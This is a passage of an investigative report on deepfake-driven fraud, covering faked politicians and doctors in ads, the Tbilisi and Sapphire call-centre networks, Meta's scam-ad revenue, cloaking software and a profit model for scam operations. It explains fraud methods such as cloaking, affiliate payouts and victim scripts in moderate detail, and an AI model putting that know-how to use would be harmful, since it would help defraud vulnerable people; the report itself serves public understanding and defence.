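A fake request for a campaign donation might be harder to recognise as fraud than the fake Cook's promise of returns, because real candidates do ask strangers for money, often urgently and in recorded messages. A phone call also has no picture, so a listener can't look for badly synchronised lips.

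### How certain the deepfakes are

A politician's denial is usually enough to establish that an endorsement of a trading platform is false, but not how it was made. An impressionist could have recorded the soundtrack, or an editor could have rearranged genuine remarks. The AIID uses the word "purported" to acknowledge this uncertainty, and the strength of the evidence that an advertisement is a deepfake varies considerably.

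The Andrew Forrest video is one of the better-documented cases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1260* (2025) records that Cybertrace, an Australian investigations firm, found it on Facebook on 27 January 2024. The fraudsters had altered footage of a talk Forrest gave for the Rhodes Trust in 2023, so anyone who has the original can see what changed. The Musk videos of 2023 also used authentic footage. In both cases the alteration is well established, and the new voice was most likely cloned, since voice cloning was already cheap.

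In the Cook case, by contrast, Blake pointed to lips out of sync with the words and slightly unusual hands, both of which suggest AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism likewise described a Facebook video of Starmer promising to rescue British citizens from "the crisis" as real-looking footage altered with AI.

Cases that begin with a victim's loss are often harder to check. The video may no longer be online when the victim realises, weeks or months after seeing the advertisement, that the money has gone. The victim may remember Musk talking about an investment but not know whether the clip was a lip-sync, a dubbed interview or a real interview beside a false caption. In a case like the Ottawa couple's, the loss may be much better documented than the deepfake.

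The difference matters little to the victim, but it matters more for the claim that AI has changed fraud, because someone could have dubbed an interview with Musk using ordinary editing software at any time in the past 20 years.

### What the people impersonated did

Most of the people impersonated could do little except warn the public. Reddy's office did so in Telangana, and Murty publicly disowned the video of her. Healey had lost his money by trusting an advertisement that used Lewis's face without his involvement. When the two met in a BBC radio studio in 2024, Lewis said how difficult he found it to be in the same room as Healey.

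Others blamed the platforms. Forrest, who has also taken Meta to court, condemned the company for failing to stop the fakes. Mellqvist told Swedish radio that he felt "great frustration" and that large companies weren't taking a hard line. Sweden's publishers reported Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, to the police over fake advertisements that misused the names of news organisations and journalists, according to Wolsky in *Swedish publishers file police report against Meta’s Zuckerberg for fraud*. Meta replied that fighting scams was a priority.

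There is much less evidence about how quickly the advertisements were removed. Meta removed the Quantum AI advertisements that Fenimore Harper had found, and CBC News got some of the fake election stories taken down. In both cases, someone outside the platform had noticed the advertisements while they were still running. Removing an advertisement does not protect anyone who has already left a phone number, since the fraudsters can continue by phone.

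Removals of individual advertisements, whatever their speed, did not stop fraudsters from returning to the same people or institutions. Fraudsters impersonated Thai PBS World presenters in June 2025 and again in August. They used Malta's prime minister in July and other Maltese ministers in October. Lewis appeared in Quantum AI advertisements in 2023, and fraudsters were still exploiting his name in 2026.

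## Doctors in advertisements for creams, supplements and cures, 2024 to 2026

Fake doctors usually sell a cream, a supplement or some drops, and they ask for far less money than a fake trading platform does. The buyer often receives something in the post, which makes the fraud harder to recognise than an investment that vanishes. The harm to the buyer's health may be more serious than the lost money.

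### Beth Holland's cream

Beth Holland, an American, has lipedema, a painful and incurable condition in which fat builds up abnormally in the legs. In 2025 she saw a Facebook advertisement for a skin cream called Svelta Venastra. Its sellers claimed that they had tested it on over 11,532 women and that 96% had noticed an improvement. Oprah Winfrey and two other celebrities appeared to recommend it, and so did Holland's own doctor, the lipedema surgeon David Amron. She paid $300 for six bottles, according to TODAY's *Woman Speaks Out After Being Scammed by Ad With Deepfake* (2025). The cream arrived but didn't help. Holland reported the payment to her credit card company as fraud and got her money back.

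The AI Incident Database's summary of *Incident 1341* omits the refund, so a reader would assume she never got her $300 back. The Guardian's mention of skin creams in February 2026 probably refers to her case, since no other title on Atherton's list of 108 incidents mentions a cream.

The fraudsters probably did not know that Amron was Holland's surgeon. He has treated lipedema for more than 30 years and founded a society for it, so many women with the condition would recognise him. Several of his other patients also bought the cream.

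In July 2026 Amron (2026) told a US Senate committee that the fraudsters had made the video by combining real footage from his YouTube channel with an AI-generated likeness and voice of his colleague Karen Herbst. *TODAY SHOW EXPOSES AI MEDICAL SCAMS TARGETING LIPEDEMA PATIENTS*, a press release reposted by Webull, adds that the fake Herbst was called "Dr. Suzanne". TODAY described the footage of Amron as digitally manipulated, but his own account suggests that the fraudsters may have left the clips of him largely unaltered and faked the people around him.

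Amron's staff warned patients on social media, reported every version of the advertisement to Meta, and contacted the search engines and the companies that had registered the websites' addresses. For 11 days a new version appeared each time an old one came down, and Amron then turned to the television networks. Meta told TODAY that the advertisement with Winfrey was no longer on Facebook, and that it uses facial recognition to find deepfakes of celebrities. That system may not cover Amron, who is known mainly to his patients. Versions of the scam have since resurfaced, and neither Amron nor TODAY could find anyone who would take responsibility for the cream.

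### Other health cases on the February list

Atherton cited Holland's incident and incidents 1359 and 1314 as examples of fake doctors and wellness marketing. Incident 1314 fits poorly because its title describes a $200,000 investment scam against a Florida grandmother, in which the fraudsters used a doctor's likeness. It shows that a doctor's face can help sell an investment, but the loss was financial and hundreds of times larger than Holland's.

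Incident 1359 concerns TikTok accounts that sold wellness products using presenters who probably don't exist. Media Matters' *Scammers seem to be using deepfake and AI-generated influencers on TikTok* (2025) describes one woman who claims in different videos to be a doctor, a former Victoria's Secret model and the wife of Korea's highest-paid plastic surgeon. She was selling batana oil for hair growth, a use no research supports. Other accounts used invented stories of infertility to sell supplements to women with polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal condition.

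Media Matters, an American media watchdog, found the same woman in the same pose on other sellers' pages. This makes her life stories very hard to believe, though a stock photograph could also appear on several pages. The accounts were gone from TikTok by 10 March 2025, within days of the article.

The fake video for a "17-hour" diabetes treatment in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1317* featured Elon Musk, not a doctor. The entry lists no buyer or sum of money, and is based on a single article about the rapper Boosie Badazz, who believed the video and helped spread it. According to Engadget's *Facebook scammers want you to think Elon Musk can cure diabetes*, similar advertisements were already on Facebook in early 2025.

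Atherton did not discuss the case of Vladimir Dobričanin, a surgeon and member of parliament in Montenegro, which is the most informative health case on the list after Holland's. Dobričanin learned of the fraud when an elderly woman asked him where she could buy the eyedrops she thought he had recommended. He then found a "very crudely" altered video of himself in which he also appeared to endorse remedies for rheumatism, constipation, impotence and parasites.

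Balkan Insight's *Celebrity Endorsement?* (2025) traces the links in these advertisements to the website of Limited Charm, which the Montenegrin company register lists as Digital Edge. The company had revenue of more than €1.6 million in 2024 and a net profit of about €76,000. It did not respond to requests for comment. The 2024 accounts can't show what the deepfakes of the surgeon Dobričanin earned, because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1338* (2026) dates them to 2025. Journalists had already written about fake endorsements connected with the company in 2021 and 2023.

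### The same script in other countries

Croatian doctors also appeared in fake advertisements in 2024. On 17 October, a Facebook video appeared to show the television host Zoran Šprajc announcing that Alemka Markotić, the director of a clinic for infectious diseases, had been murdered because of her remedy for joint pain. The video then cut to her supposed last interview, in which she promoted the remedy.

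Faktograf's *AI-generated video emerges claiming Alemka Markotić was murdered* (2024) reports that the link led to a copy of the health ministry's website, where buyers of a product called Hondrosol were promised a state refund of half the price if they hurried, because supposedly only six packs were left. The text referred to Markotić as a man throughout. Photographers took pictures of her at a colleague's funeral six days after the video appeared.

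Six weeks earlier, fraudsters had used nearly the same scheme with the neurosurgeon Josip Paladino. It involved a pain treatment called Steplex, another copy of the ministry's website and a fake news item about an assault on him (AI Incident Database, 2026). In August, a video of the immunologist Stipan Jonjić promoted a product against parasites over conventional treatment. One woman reportedly bought it (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1457*, 2026).

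Three Bulgarian entries from 2024 (incidents 1461 to 1463) involve local figures and products for joint pain and other complaints. In Albania and Kosovo, fraudsters paired a doctor with a journalist, as they had paired Markotić with Šprajc. The doctor seems to make the sales pitch sound expert, and the journalist makes it look like news. Atherton added all these Balkan cases in spring 2026 after searching the region's press for incidents he had missed, so their late addition doesn't mean the fraud had just reached the region.

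The database also includes a case from New Zealand (incident 1102), honey sold as an Alzheimer's treatment (1564) and a fake of the Slovenian surgeon Erik Brecelj (1819). The American journalist Maria Shriver, who founded an Alzheimer's charity, disowned a video and website for a supplement that supposedly slowed the disease. In *Shriver Warns the Public*, she said people had already paid for it because she appeared to endorse it.

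### Real doctors and invented ones

In August 2025, David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of public health at the University of Liverpool who specialises in children's health, learned of a fake TikTok video that showed him talking about the menopause. Someone had altered footage of his conference talk on health inequality so that he appeared to describe "thermometer leg", the supposed habit of sticking one leg out of bed when too hot, and to recommend a probiotic from a company called Wellness Nest.

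*Revealed* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that TikTok first told the university that the videos broke no rules. After Taylor-Robinson and his children complained, TikTok limited the videos' reach but left them up. It banned the account only after Full Fact wrote to it on 24 September, more than six weeks after he learned of the fakes. TikTok blamed a moderation error. By then the thermometer leg video had over 365,000 views.

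The same account had eight videos of Duncan Selbie, a former head of England's public health agency, who called his fake "an amazing imitation". Full Fact also found fakes of specialists from Stanford and Harvard, and suggested that doctors who appear on podcasts are obvious targets. A podcast provides a long, clear recording of someone looking at an interviewer and talking about health, which is nearly all the material needed to make a lip-sync video. EBU Spotlight's *‘Deepfake epidemic’* traces a TikTok advertisement with the British doctor Karan Rajan to a podcast interview.

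In January 2026, videos advertising weight-loss patches (incident 1405) showed people who claimed to work at Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust, a London hospital trust, using the patches and getting thinner. None of them were real doctors. The trust stated in *Fraudulent weight loss videos on social media* (2026) that the people named and pictured were not its staff. Its deputy chief medical officer, Daghni Rajasingam, told Pye that, as far as the trust knew, the videos were AI-generated (*Hospital warns of AI-generated videos falsely showing doctors endorsing weight loss products*, 2026). About a month later King's College Hospital, also in London, issued much the same warning, according to Healthcare Management's *Fraudulent weight loss advertisement warning*.

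Strictly, an invented doctor isn't a deepfake, because no actual person appears to say anything. The fraudsters in this case were impersonating a hospital. Dobričanin and Taylor-Robinson complained because acquaintances recognised them, a risk that fraudsters avoid by inventing a doctor. But an invented doctor has no patients or followers who already trust him.

Some fraudsters have mixed real and invented details in one doctor. In the Ponemon Sullivan Report's *Criminals impersonate doctor with deepfake ads, sell supplements. Could you tell?* (2026), the doctor Maurice Sholas describes videos that changed his appearance slightly, gave him another voice and never mentioned his name, but left his name tag visible on his lab coat. The "Dr. Suzanne" with Herbst's face is a similar mixture.

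Buyers should be able to expose an invented doctor by checking a medical register or a hospital's staff list, but the same check would show that Amron and Taylor-Robinson are real and well qualified. When the doctor is real, buyers have to find out whether he recommended the product, as the woman in Montenegro did by asking.

### Small payments from many buyers

Holland's $300 is close to the few other figures available. Report Fraud, the British fraud-reporting service, received 48 reports about fraudulent weight-loss injections between March 2022 and June 2026, with an average loss of £229, according to Which?'s *Deepfake doctors used to peddle weight-loss patches*. Those reports include cases where the advertising didn't use AI. Des Healey lost £75,000 to the fake Martin Lewis, about 330 times that average.

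A health fraud therefore needs many buyers, and some attract them. FOX 32 Chicago's *BBB LipoMax warning* (2026) says that the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that collects consumer complaints, counted more than 170 reports over two months about a weight-loss product called LipoMax. If each report represented a $300 loss, which is only a guess, the total would be about $51,000, slightly more than one older American woman lost to a fake Elon Musk.

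Most buyers probably never report the purchase, because someone who receives a cream that doesn't work may not think of it as a crime. Yoav Keren, whose company BrandShield protects pharmaceutical brands, told TODAY that such scams make "billions of dollars", but the article gives no basis for the figure and his company sells protection against them.

Victims can lose more than the price of the product. In 2025, fraudsters deceived people in Sweden with fakes of several doctors, including Agnes Wold, who answers health questions on public radio. The fraudsters then stole victims' card details, according to a Stockholm police notice collected by the AI Incident Database.

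It can also be hard to say who committed the fraud, because a seller can profit from a fake doctor without having made or ordered one. Wellness Nest pays affiliates, people who earn money by sending it customers, and many of the accounts that posted deepfakes linked to its website. The company told Full Fact that these accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it and had earlier said that it never used AI-generated content. It did not answer when Full Fact asked whether any of the links belonged to its affiliate programme or had produced sales. Full Fact also found a blog, not shown to be run by the company, that explained how to earn money from Wellness Nest by making deepfakes.

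### Evidence of harm to patients

None of the health advertising cases on the February list includes a documented injury. Holland's cream did nothing. Amron warned the Senate that patients "may delay legitimate medical care", which is plausible for a disease that gets worse over time, but he described no patient who had done so.

Dobričanin said that the advertisements often tell people to stop their prescribed treatment. Madhyamam Online's *Experts sound alarm over rising use of 'deepfake' doctors* mentions fakes in which doctors claim that metformin, a standard diabetes drug, could be fatal. A diabetic who believed that and stopped taking metformin could become seriously ill even if the substitute were harmless. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Used to Impersonate Doctor and Promote Illegal Medicines in Brazil* (2026) reports that police raided a group that had allegedly faked the well-known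 doctor Drauzio Varella to sell unapproved medicines. Such medicines may carry their own risks.

The best evidence that buyers abandon treatment comes from a case in which the role of AI is unclear. On 12 May 2026, authorities in 15 countries acted against a group that had sold more than 400 differently named supplements across Europe, often using famous names and fake doctors. Eurojust's *Takedown of criminal group selling fake medicines and supplements* (2026) puts the group's transactions at €240 million or more. Call-centre workers posed as doctors and told people with serious diseases that the supplements would treat them. Investigators found that victims had stopped taking the medication their own doctors prescribed.

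Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, did not say how many victims did so or what happened to them. It said the supplements had no effect on the human body, but it also said the authorities had not yet analysed the products they seized.

Eurojust didn't mention AI either. Komersant's *Counterfeit medicines worth hundreds of millions of euros* lists deepfakes among the group's methods. But The Brussels Times' *Europol helps dismantle €240m counterfeit medicine network across Europe* (2026) reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, believes the group had operated for nearly two decades and took up to €70 million in 2021 alone. Voice cloning was not yet cheap then, so the group evidently could persuade sick people on a large scale without it. On a smaller scale, Media Matters found that sellers of weight-loss products on TikTok also used fake doctors before deepfakes, with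 stock photographs in 2021 and silent, nodding deepfakes in 2023.

Harm from a fake doctor would be hard to detect even if it were common. When a patient's diabetes worsens, his medical records show the diabetes, and perhaps nobody asks which videos he watched. No study seems to have followed buyers to see whether they skipped treatment. The lack of recorded injuries is therefore weak evidence that these advertisements are safe.

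### What doctors and medical bodies did

The doctors' own complaints achieved little. Dobričanin said Facebook and Instagram told him it wasn't their job to judge what is legal, and blocked him from getting more information about the fake profiles. Sholas wrote to the account that had posted the fakes of him, and it blocked him. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used in Fraudulent Medical Product Scams in Germany* (2026) says that many advertisements featuring the German doctor Eckart von Hirschhausen stayed online despite legal action. The BMJ, a medical journal, reported in 2024 that fraudsters had faked the British television doctor Hilary Jones. In December 2025 Full Fact found a clip of that fake still on Facebook, though with a fact-checking label.

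Medical bodies have mostly issued warnings. In about 2022, two years before the Markotić video, the Croatian Medical Association urged the state to act against fake interviews with doctors. The country's medicines agency told people not to buy from illegal suppliers, and the health ministry later issued its own warning after repeated fakes of Paladino. The London hospitals asked people to report the videos or told them the endorsements were false. A notice on a hospital's website will reach patients who check there, but not the people most at risk, who see the advertisement without checking.

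TODAY advised viewers to ask their doctor before buying a medical product and to pay by credit card. Holland's case supports both suggestions, since Amron could have told her the endorsement was false and her card company refunded her. TODAY also recommended reading the comments under an advertisement, but this is less dependable. Denise, a woman misled by a Facebook advertisement for a glucose monitor, told Which? that she noticed a comment exposing it only when she saw the post again. One viewer's comment under the thermometer leg video, "OMG that's so me," contained no warning.

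## The business behind the videos: advertisements, cloaking and call centres

In October 2023 Annika Gustafson, a retired journalist in northern Sweden, saw a Facebook advertisement that looked like a newspaper article. According to the article, a well-known Swedish television presenter was making money in her sleep. Gustafson thought it was a hoax until she noticed that a journalist from Aftonbladet, a national newspaper, had supposedly checked the story. She needed money for dental work, so she typed in her contact details. Within five months she had lost all her savings and owed 100,000 kronor, about $10,000.

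Few victims' cases are as well documented as Gustafson's. Swedish Television obtained 1.9 terabytes of files from two groups of call centres and shared them with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists (*Scam Empire Investigation Spurs Official Probe in Georgia*, OCCRP, 2025). The fullest account of the case, in the European Press Prize's *Scam empire*, draws on recorded calls and the fraudsters' payment logs.

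### One victim's route

A marketing firm called Oray Ads supplied Gustafson's details to A.K. Group, a company with three offices in Tbilisi, Georgia. A man who called himself Lucas Hoffman rang and persuaded her to pay about $250 to join Golden Currencies, an investment platform. It had a logo and a website, but reporters could not identify a company behind it. Minutes later she heard from "Anthony Adams", who was supposedly a senior financial adviser in Britain but worked at the call centre in Tbilisi.

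Adams had her install AnyDesk, a program that let him watch her screen while he told her where to move the mouse. On their first call he told her she had already made $19. In January she sent $2,500 for a "risk free" deal in Tesla shares, and three days later the platform showed a balance of $6,288. Nobody had bought any shares, and Tesla's share price was falling that month.

He then helped her borrow about €9,000 for a Bitcoin investment. Wise, an online payment company, blocked the transfer, so he had her send the money from her bank to an obscure cryptocurrency exchange. He told her what to say if the bank asked questions, including that nobody had helped her. When she asked to withdraw the €74,000 she thought she had earned, she received an official-looking notice about suspected money laundering. Adams told her another large payment would release the funds.

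Gustafson had nothing left to pay. A.K. Group's "recovery department" contacted other victims at this stage, according to *THE MILKING* by Qurium, a Swedish digital forensics organisation that analysed the leaked files alongside the journalists. A recovery agent poses as an official, perhaps from a British bank regulator, and admits that the platform was a fraud. He says the authorities have found the victim's money and need only a deposit to release it. In another version, a "lawyer" asks for 10% of the sum in advance. Qurium thought the department had little success because its targets had run out of money and become suspicious.

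AI played almost no part in Gustafson's case. OCCRP mentions no deepfake in the advertisement. The clearest trace of AI was a doctored British passport with an AI-generated picture, which reporters found on Adams's computer. Other people reached the call centres through faked endorsements. Financial Mirror describes a Spanish victim who saw a fake clip of the television host Pablo Motos recommending a €250 investment. A man whom OCCRP calls Mark lost over $32,000 after an apparent endorsement by the British presenter Ben Fogle, who said that even his own mother believed it.

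### Marketers and call-centre agents

The larger of the two operations, which Qurium calls the Sapphire Network, had offices in Israel and several European countries. Qurium's *THE HUNT* describes how it found its victims. The network hired affiliates, independent marketers who bought advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, X and elsewhere. A tracking service called GetLinked recorded which affiliate brought in each victim. The affiliate earned about $1,000 once the victim deposited $250. Paying four times the deposit made sense because the network expected the average depositor to hand over at least $14,000 eventually.

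The price depended on how much money people in a country were likely to have. Qurium (2025) found rates of $1,350 for a Canadian and $1,250 for a Spaniard. Affiliates earned nothing for a view or a click, so they had a reason to keep trying new faces and headlines until people paid. This probably explains much of the repetition Atherton noticed in the AI Incident Database.

Affiliates used "Quantum AI" and similar names, such as Bitcoin Billionaire, as bait so that the public would not learn which platforms the call centres ran. Qurium counted 40 such platforms in the Sapphire Network, and OCCRP later counted 81 in *These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network*. Someone who clicks on a Quantum AI advertisement may therefore end up with any of dozens of fake brokers. Large players may still be behind the name. In 2024 Unit 42, a team of security researchers, started from a Quantum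 AI campaign and traced several other deepfake campaigns, in different languages, to the same group. The group used hundreds of web domains, which had averaged 114,000 visits each.

Sources disagree about whether the affiliates know whom they work for. OCCRP found no evidence that they did, but listed warning signs such as unlicensed platforms and very high fees. Qurium thinks they must know, because they impersonate celebrities, hide their pages from outsiders and take payment in cryptocurrency. Qurium's view seems more plausible for the affiliates who wrote the fake news stories themselves than for every firm that passed on a list of names.

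At the call centres, "conversion" agents like Hoffman made the first call to people who had registered, sometimes within minutes, and worked from a script. About one in 14 of those people deposited money. The agents avoided some nationalities, including Americans and Germans, probably for fear of lawsuits. They also noted what had drawn each person in. One recorded that a 63-year-old Canadian who owned a company was "impressed with Elon Musk platform" and might invest more.

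"Retention" agents like Adams then took over, often for six months or longer. A senior colleague, the "whisperer", listened in on new agents' calls and told them what to say. Managers recorded the calls, displayed a table of the most successful agents and gave bonuses, including a Rolex. Some agents in Tbilisi earned over $20,000 in a good month, while the average monthly income in Georgia is about $750.

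According to OCCRP, the Sapphire Network took $240 million from over 26,000 people between 2021 and 2024, or about $9,200 each. A.K. Group took $35.3 million from about 6,200 people, or $5,700 each. Both averages are well below the $14,000 that Qurium mentions. Daily Maverick (2025) puts deposits to the Sapphire Network at $247 million and found that victims withdrew only $7 million.

### Meta's internal documents

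On 6 November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Atherton cited the database's entry on the report, incident 1268, when he wrote that deepfakes fit neatly into the platforms' advertising systems. The articles are available in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. That total includes advertisements for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so the share from fraud alone is smaller, and the share from deepfakes smaller still. Staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which showed clear signs of fraud, and that these earned Meta about $7 billion a year. If both estimates are right, advertisers paid roughly $1.28 for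 every thousand times one of these higher-risk advertisements appeared.

In November 2024, Meta staff wrote that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk, including those that falsely claim to represent a public figure or a brand. This is the figure most relevant to deepfakes, but many of these advertisements may have used only a photograph or a logo.

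Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. When they were less certain, Meta charged the advertiser more, a measure it called "penalty bids". Some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. In April 2025 staff found $250,000 worth of fraudulent cryptocurrency advertisements from an account in the name of Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag the account. Meta said it had removed the advertisements for other reasons. Its system for personalising advertisements also tended to show more scam advertisements to people who had clicked on one.

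Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million such advertisements so far in 2025. He also said that penalty bids had reduced both scam reports and advertising revenue in tests.

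Stone's objection to the 10.1% is reasonable, but without a corrected figure nobody outside Meta can tell how much it matters. The fall in reports may not mean fewer scams, because people who get no response may stop reporting. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports about fraudulent messages.

Reuters reported in December that Meta had earned over $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, and that its staff calculated about 19% of this came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. The team's results suggest that Meta could reduce such advertising considerably when it tried.

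Jeff Horwitz, one of the two reporters, also tested the system. Through intermediaries who knew he wanted to run banned advertisements, he advertised a weekly return of 10%. He planned to spend about $300. The advertisements reached more than 20,000 people, and over three dozen got in touch. He told them it was a journalistic test. If he spent the whole sum, each person reached cost about 1.5 cents, close to the roughly two pence for the faked videos of Keir Starmer.

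Meta's software offered to improve Horwitz's advertisements. It used AI to produce ten new versions, some with generated people of different ethnicities and one with the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It would have shown all ten and moved his money to those that performed best, but he declined. Atherton argued in February, without an example, that fraudsters can adjust their fakes according to what draws responses. This case provides one, and it shows that the platform will do much of the work for them.

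At the end of December Reuters described how Meta had dealt with regulators in Japan. Its staff worked out which words and celebrity names people there used to search its public library of advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. They wanted to make the scams "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Stone replied that Meta had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as the library. Even so, searching the library for famous names may undercount scams.

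Lawsuits have since drawn on the disclosures. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of helping to create the ads. *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads* (Richards, 2026) describes a class action alleging that Meta also showed victims advertisements for fake recovery services. In another case, Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (MediaPost, 2026).

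### Cloaking

To keep a scam advertisement running for long, the fraudster has to hide the page it links to from the platform. Cloaking software does this by checking each visitor's location and device, and whether the web address contains the code that a click on the paid advertisement would add. It sends likely victims to the scam page and everyone else, including most reviewers and automated scanners, to a harmless "white page" about, for example, shoes or board games.

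Two security companies, Infoblox and Confiant, carried out the largest study of the practice so far. They examined Keitaro, a commercial program that advertisers use to track campaign results and fraudsters use to sort visitors. Infoblox looked for suspicious domains in internet address records, spam and website content. Confiant, which screens close to 90 billion advertisement views a month for publishers, looked for them in advertising. The two sets of domains hardly overlapped, so either company alone would have missed a large share of them.

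In the four months from 1 October 2025, researchers found about 15,500 domains being used maliciously with Keitaro. Investment scams were the largest category, but the total also includes fake technical support, bogus gift cards and password-stealing software. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1486* wrongly applies the whole figure to AI-themed investment scams, and its title attributes them to a single "network". Infoblox describes many separate groups, only some of which use AI. Fraudsters also register domains in bulk, with names such as lumitexaihub and lumitexaicloud, so there are far fewer schemes than domains.

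One of the groups, which Confiant calls FaiKast, makes deepfakes of television newsreaders for viewers in France, Britain, Canada, Japan and Kazakhstan. The videos lead to close copies of news sites and then to platforms with names like Pyravelon and, again, Quantum AI. Another group uses fake articles without celebrities, presenting AI itself as the expert that makes trading easy.

Keitaro's developer, Apliteni, responded quickly when the researchers reported over a hundred domains, and cancelled the accounts of more than a dozen groups. But many of the domains had no valid licence, and some of the criminals were running illegal copies of the program, which Apliteni can't switch off by closing an account.

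### Compounds in South-East Asia

The staff in Tbilisi had applied for their jobs. In parts of South-East Asia, by contrast, criminal gangs run guarded compounds where many of the workers are trafficking victims forced to defraud people online. Meta has cited estimates that these scam compounds cost consumers $63 billion a year worldwide, counting every kind of scam they run.

Deepfakes can help supply scam operations with workers. In incident 1291, a South Korean ring allegedly used deepfake identities to traffic people into such operations in Cambodia.

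Software companies also supply the compounds. Incident 1588 concerns a trafficked worker in Myanmar who reportedly had to use a platform called KT. Incident 1589 concerns 007TG, a platform that reportedly served scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds. That figure is the networks' proceeds, not the platform's revenue or the amount AI added. Atherton calls both platforms "purportedly AI-powered", a sensible qualifier because the "AI" label is used to market software to criminals as well as investments to victims.

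Incident 1824, a Taiwanese romance fraud that involved voice-changing software, led to charges against 57 people, who had worked in teams. The man in Indore who posed as a woman on a matrimonial site used a similar app. When a Canadian customer refused to invest more, a team leader at A.K. Group suggested that "maybe he will open up with a girl". With a voice changer, any agent could make such a call, so a large operation could need fewer staff.

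### What cheaper video is worth

The leaked accounts allow an estimate of how much profit rises when fakes get cheaper. Suppose that 1,000 people leave their phone numbers, and that the affiliates and the call centre are one business.

| Item | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Takings | 7% deposit and lose $9,000 each | $630,000 |
| Payment fees | 15% of takings | $94,500 |
| Staff | 30% of takings | $189,000 |
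| Advertising | $40 per person who registers | $40,000 |
| Videos | Several batches, mostly labour | $1,000 |
| Profit | | $305,500 |

The share who deposit and the average loss come from the Sapphire Network's records. The network had 480 employees in August 2023. If each cost an assumed $3,000 a month, the total would have been about $17 million a year, close to 30% of the network's average annual takings of $60 million. The payment fee is a guess. Horwitz's enquiries cost about $8 each, but some came from countries where advertising is cheap, and he wasn't asking for phone numbers. An affiliate who receives $1,000 per depositor earns an average of $70 per registration, so spending $40 to get each registration leaves him a reasonable profit. The computing for 50 lip-sync videos costs less than $7, so nearly all of the $1,000 for the videos is labour.

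| Change | Profit | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Videos cost nothing | $306,500 | 0.3% |
| Advertising costs half as much | $325,500 | 6.5% |
| Average loss rises by 10% | $340,150 | 11% |
| 8% deposit instead of 7% | $355,000 | 16% |
| Staff cost half as much | $400,000 | 31% |

Free videos barely increase profit. Even if a batch had cost $10,000 when it required hired impersonators and film editors, eliminating that cost would have raised profit by only about 3%.

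The advertising figure is the least certain. OCCRP found that one of the operations, presumably the larger, paid its marketers at least $10.3 million in the first seven months of 2023 and $7.3 million in the same months of 2024. If the Sapphire Network's takings ran at their four-year average, those payments were 29% and 21% of its takings, whereas Qurium puts the marketers' share at 10% or more. If advertising costs $150 per registration, which is within OCCRP's range, profit falls to $195,500. Halving the advertising cost then raises profit by 38%, compared with 25% from the extra depositors. Free videos still add only 0.5%.

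The same uncertainty affects Meta's penalty bids. If advertising costs $40 per registration, doubling the price would cut profit by only 13%, and the fraud would continue. If it costs $150, doubling the price would cut profit by more than three-quarters. A seller of $300 creams would probably give up sooner, because it has much less to gain from each customer.

But a deepfake can earn far more than it saves. Each additional depositor brings in $4,950 after payment fees and staff costs, nearly five times the entire video budget. If a cloned presenter persuades one more person in a thousand to deposit than a photograph would, the video easily pays for itself. If the same advertising money produces twice as many registrations, the advertising cost of each one halves. The affiliates almost certainly know whether deepfakes do better, since they track every click and deposit, but nobody seems to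 have published a comparison with photographs.

### An older trade with better advertisements

The trade existed before cheap deepfakes. OCCRP's earlier investigation, *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center*, describes a multilingual call centre that sold cryptocurrency and shares. Reporters called it "an old-fashioned boiler-room scam" with the reach of social media. A boiler room is an office whose salespeople push worthless investments by phone. OCCRP's *Down the Bitcoin Funnel* shows that marketers were already finding customers for such brokers through fake endorsements by the singer Adele and the footballer Marcus Rashford. The Sapphire Network was taking deposits in January 2021, before voice cloning became cheap.

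In the leaked files, AI appears mainly in some of the advertisements and in the faces on fake passports. People made the phone calls, coached the victims, moved the money through shell companies and posed as officials who offered to recover it. On this evidence, AI had improved one part of an existing business without changing how it made money.

The argument that AI has changed more than that rests on reach and speed. A gang can now produce a convincing local newsreader for Kazakhstan or Guernsey in an afternoon, fill a website with generated articles and let the platform's own software test the results. This opens up markets that were once too small to bother with, and an average over 1,000 registrations doesn't capture that gain. The leaked records also end in February 2025, before some of the best tools appeared, so they are good evidence of how the trade worked in its first years with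 deepfakes but weaker evidence for late 2026.

The calculation suggests that the business would change most if gangs automated the work of their staff. Staff are the largest cost, so automating their work would add far more to profit than any saving on video. One early sign of this is that a group Confiant calls WickedWally, which offers Americans fake debt relief, uses a chatbot to "qualify" people before they ring a call centre. A voice agent could probably already make Hoffman's short scripted call. Adams's job was harder because he rang Gustafson for months, sometimes several times a day, filled in her loan applications and found another route when Wise blocked the payment. No published investigation seems to have found a gang that has automated all of this work.

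## How the cases were counted, and what the count can show

Someone who saw the fake Roger Cook advertisement told Western Australia's consumer watchdog, which warned the public. ABC reported the warning, the AI Incident Database received ABC's story, and an editor numbered the case 1261. In February 2026 it was one of the 108 cases in Atherton's roundup.

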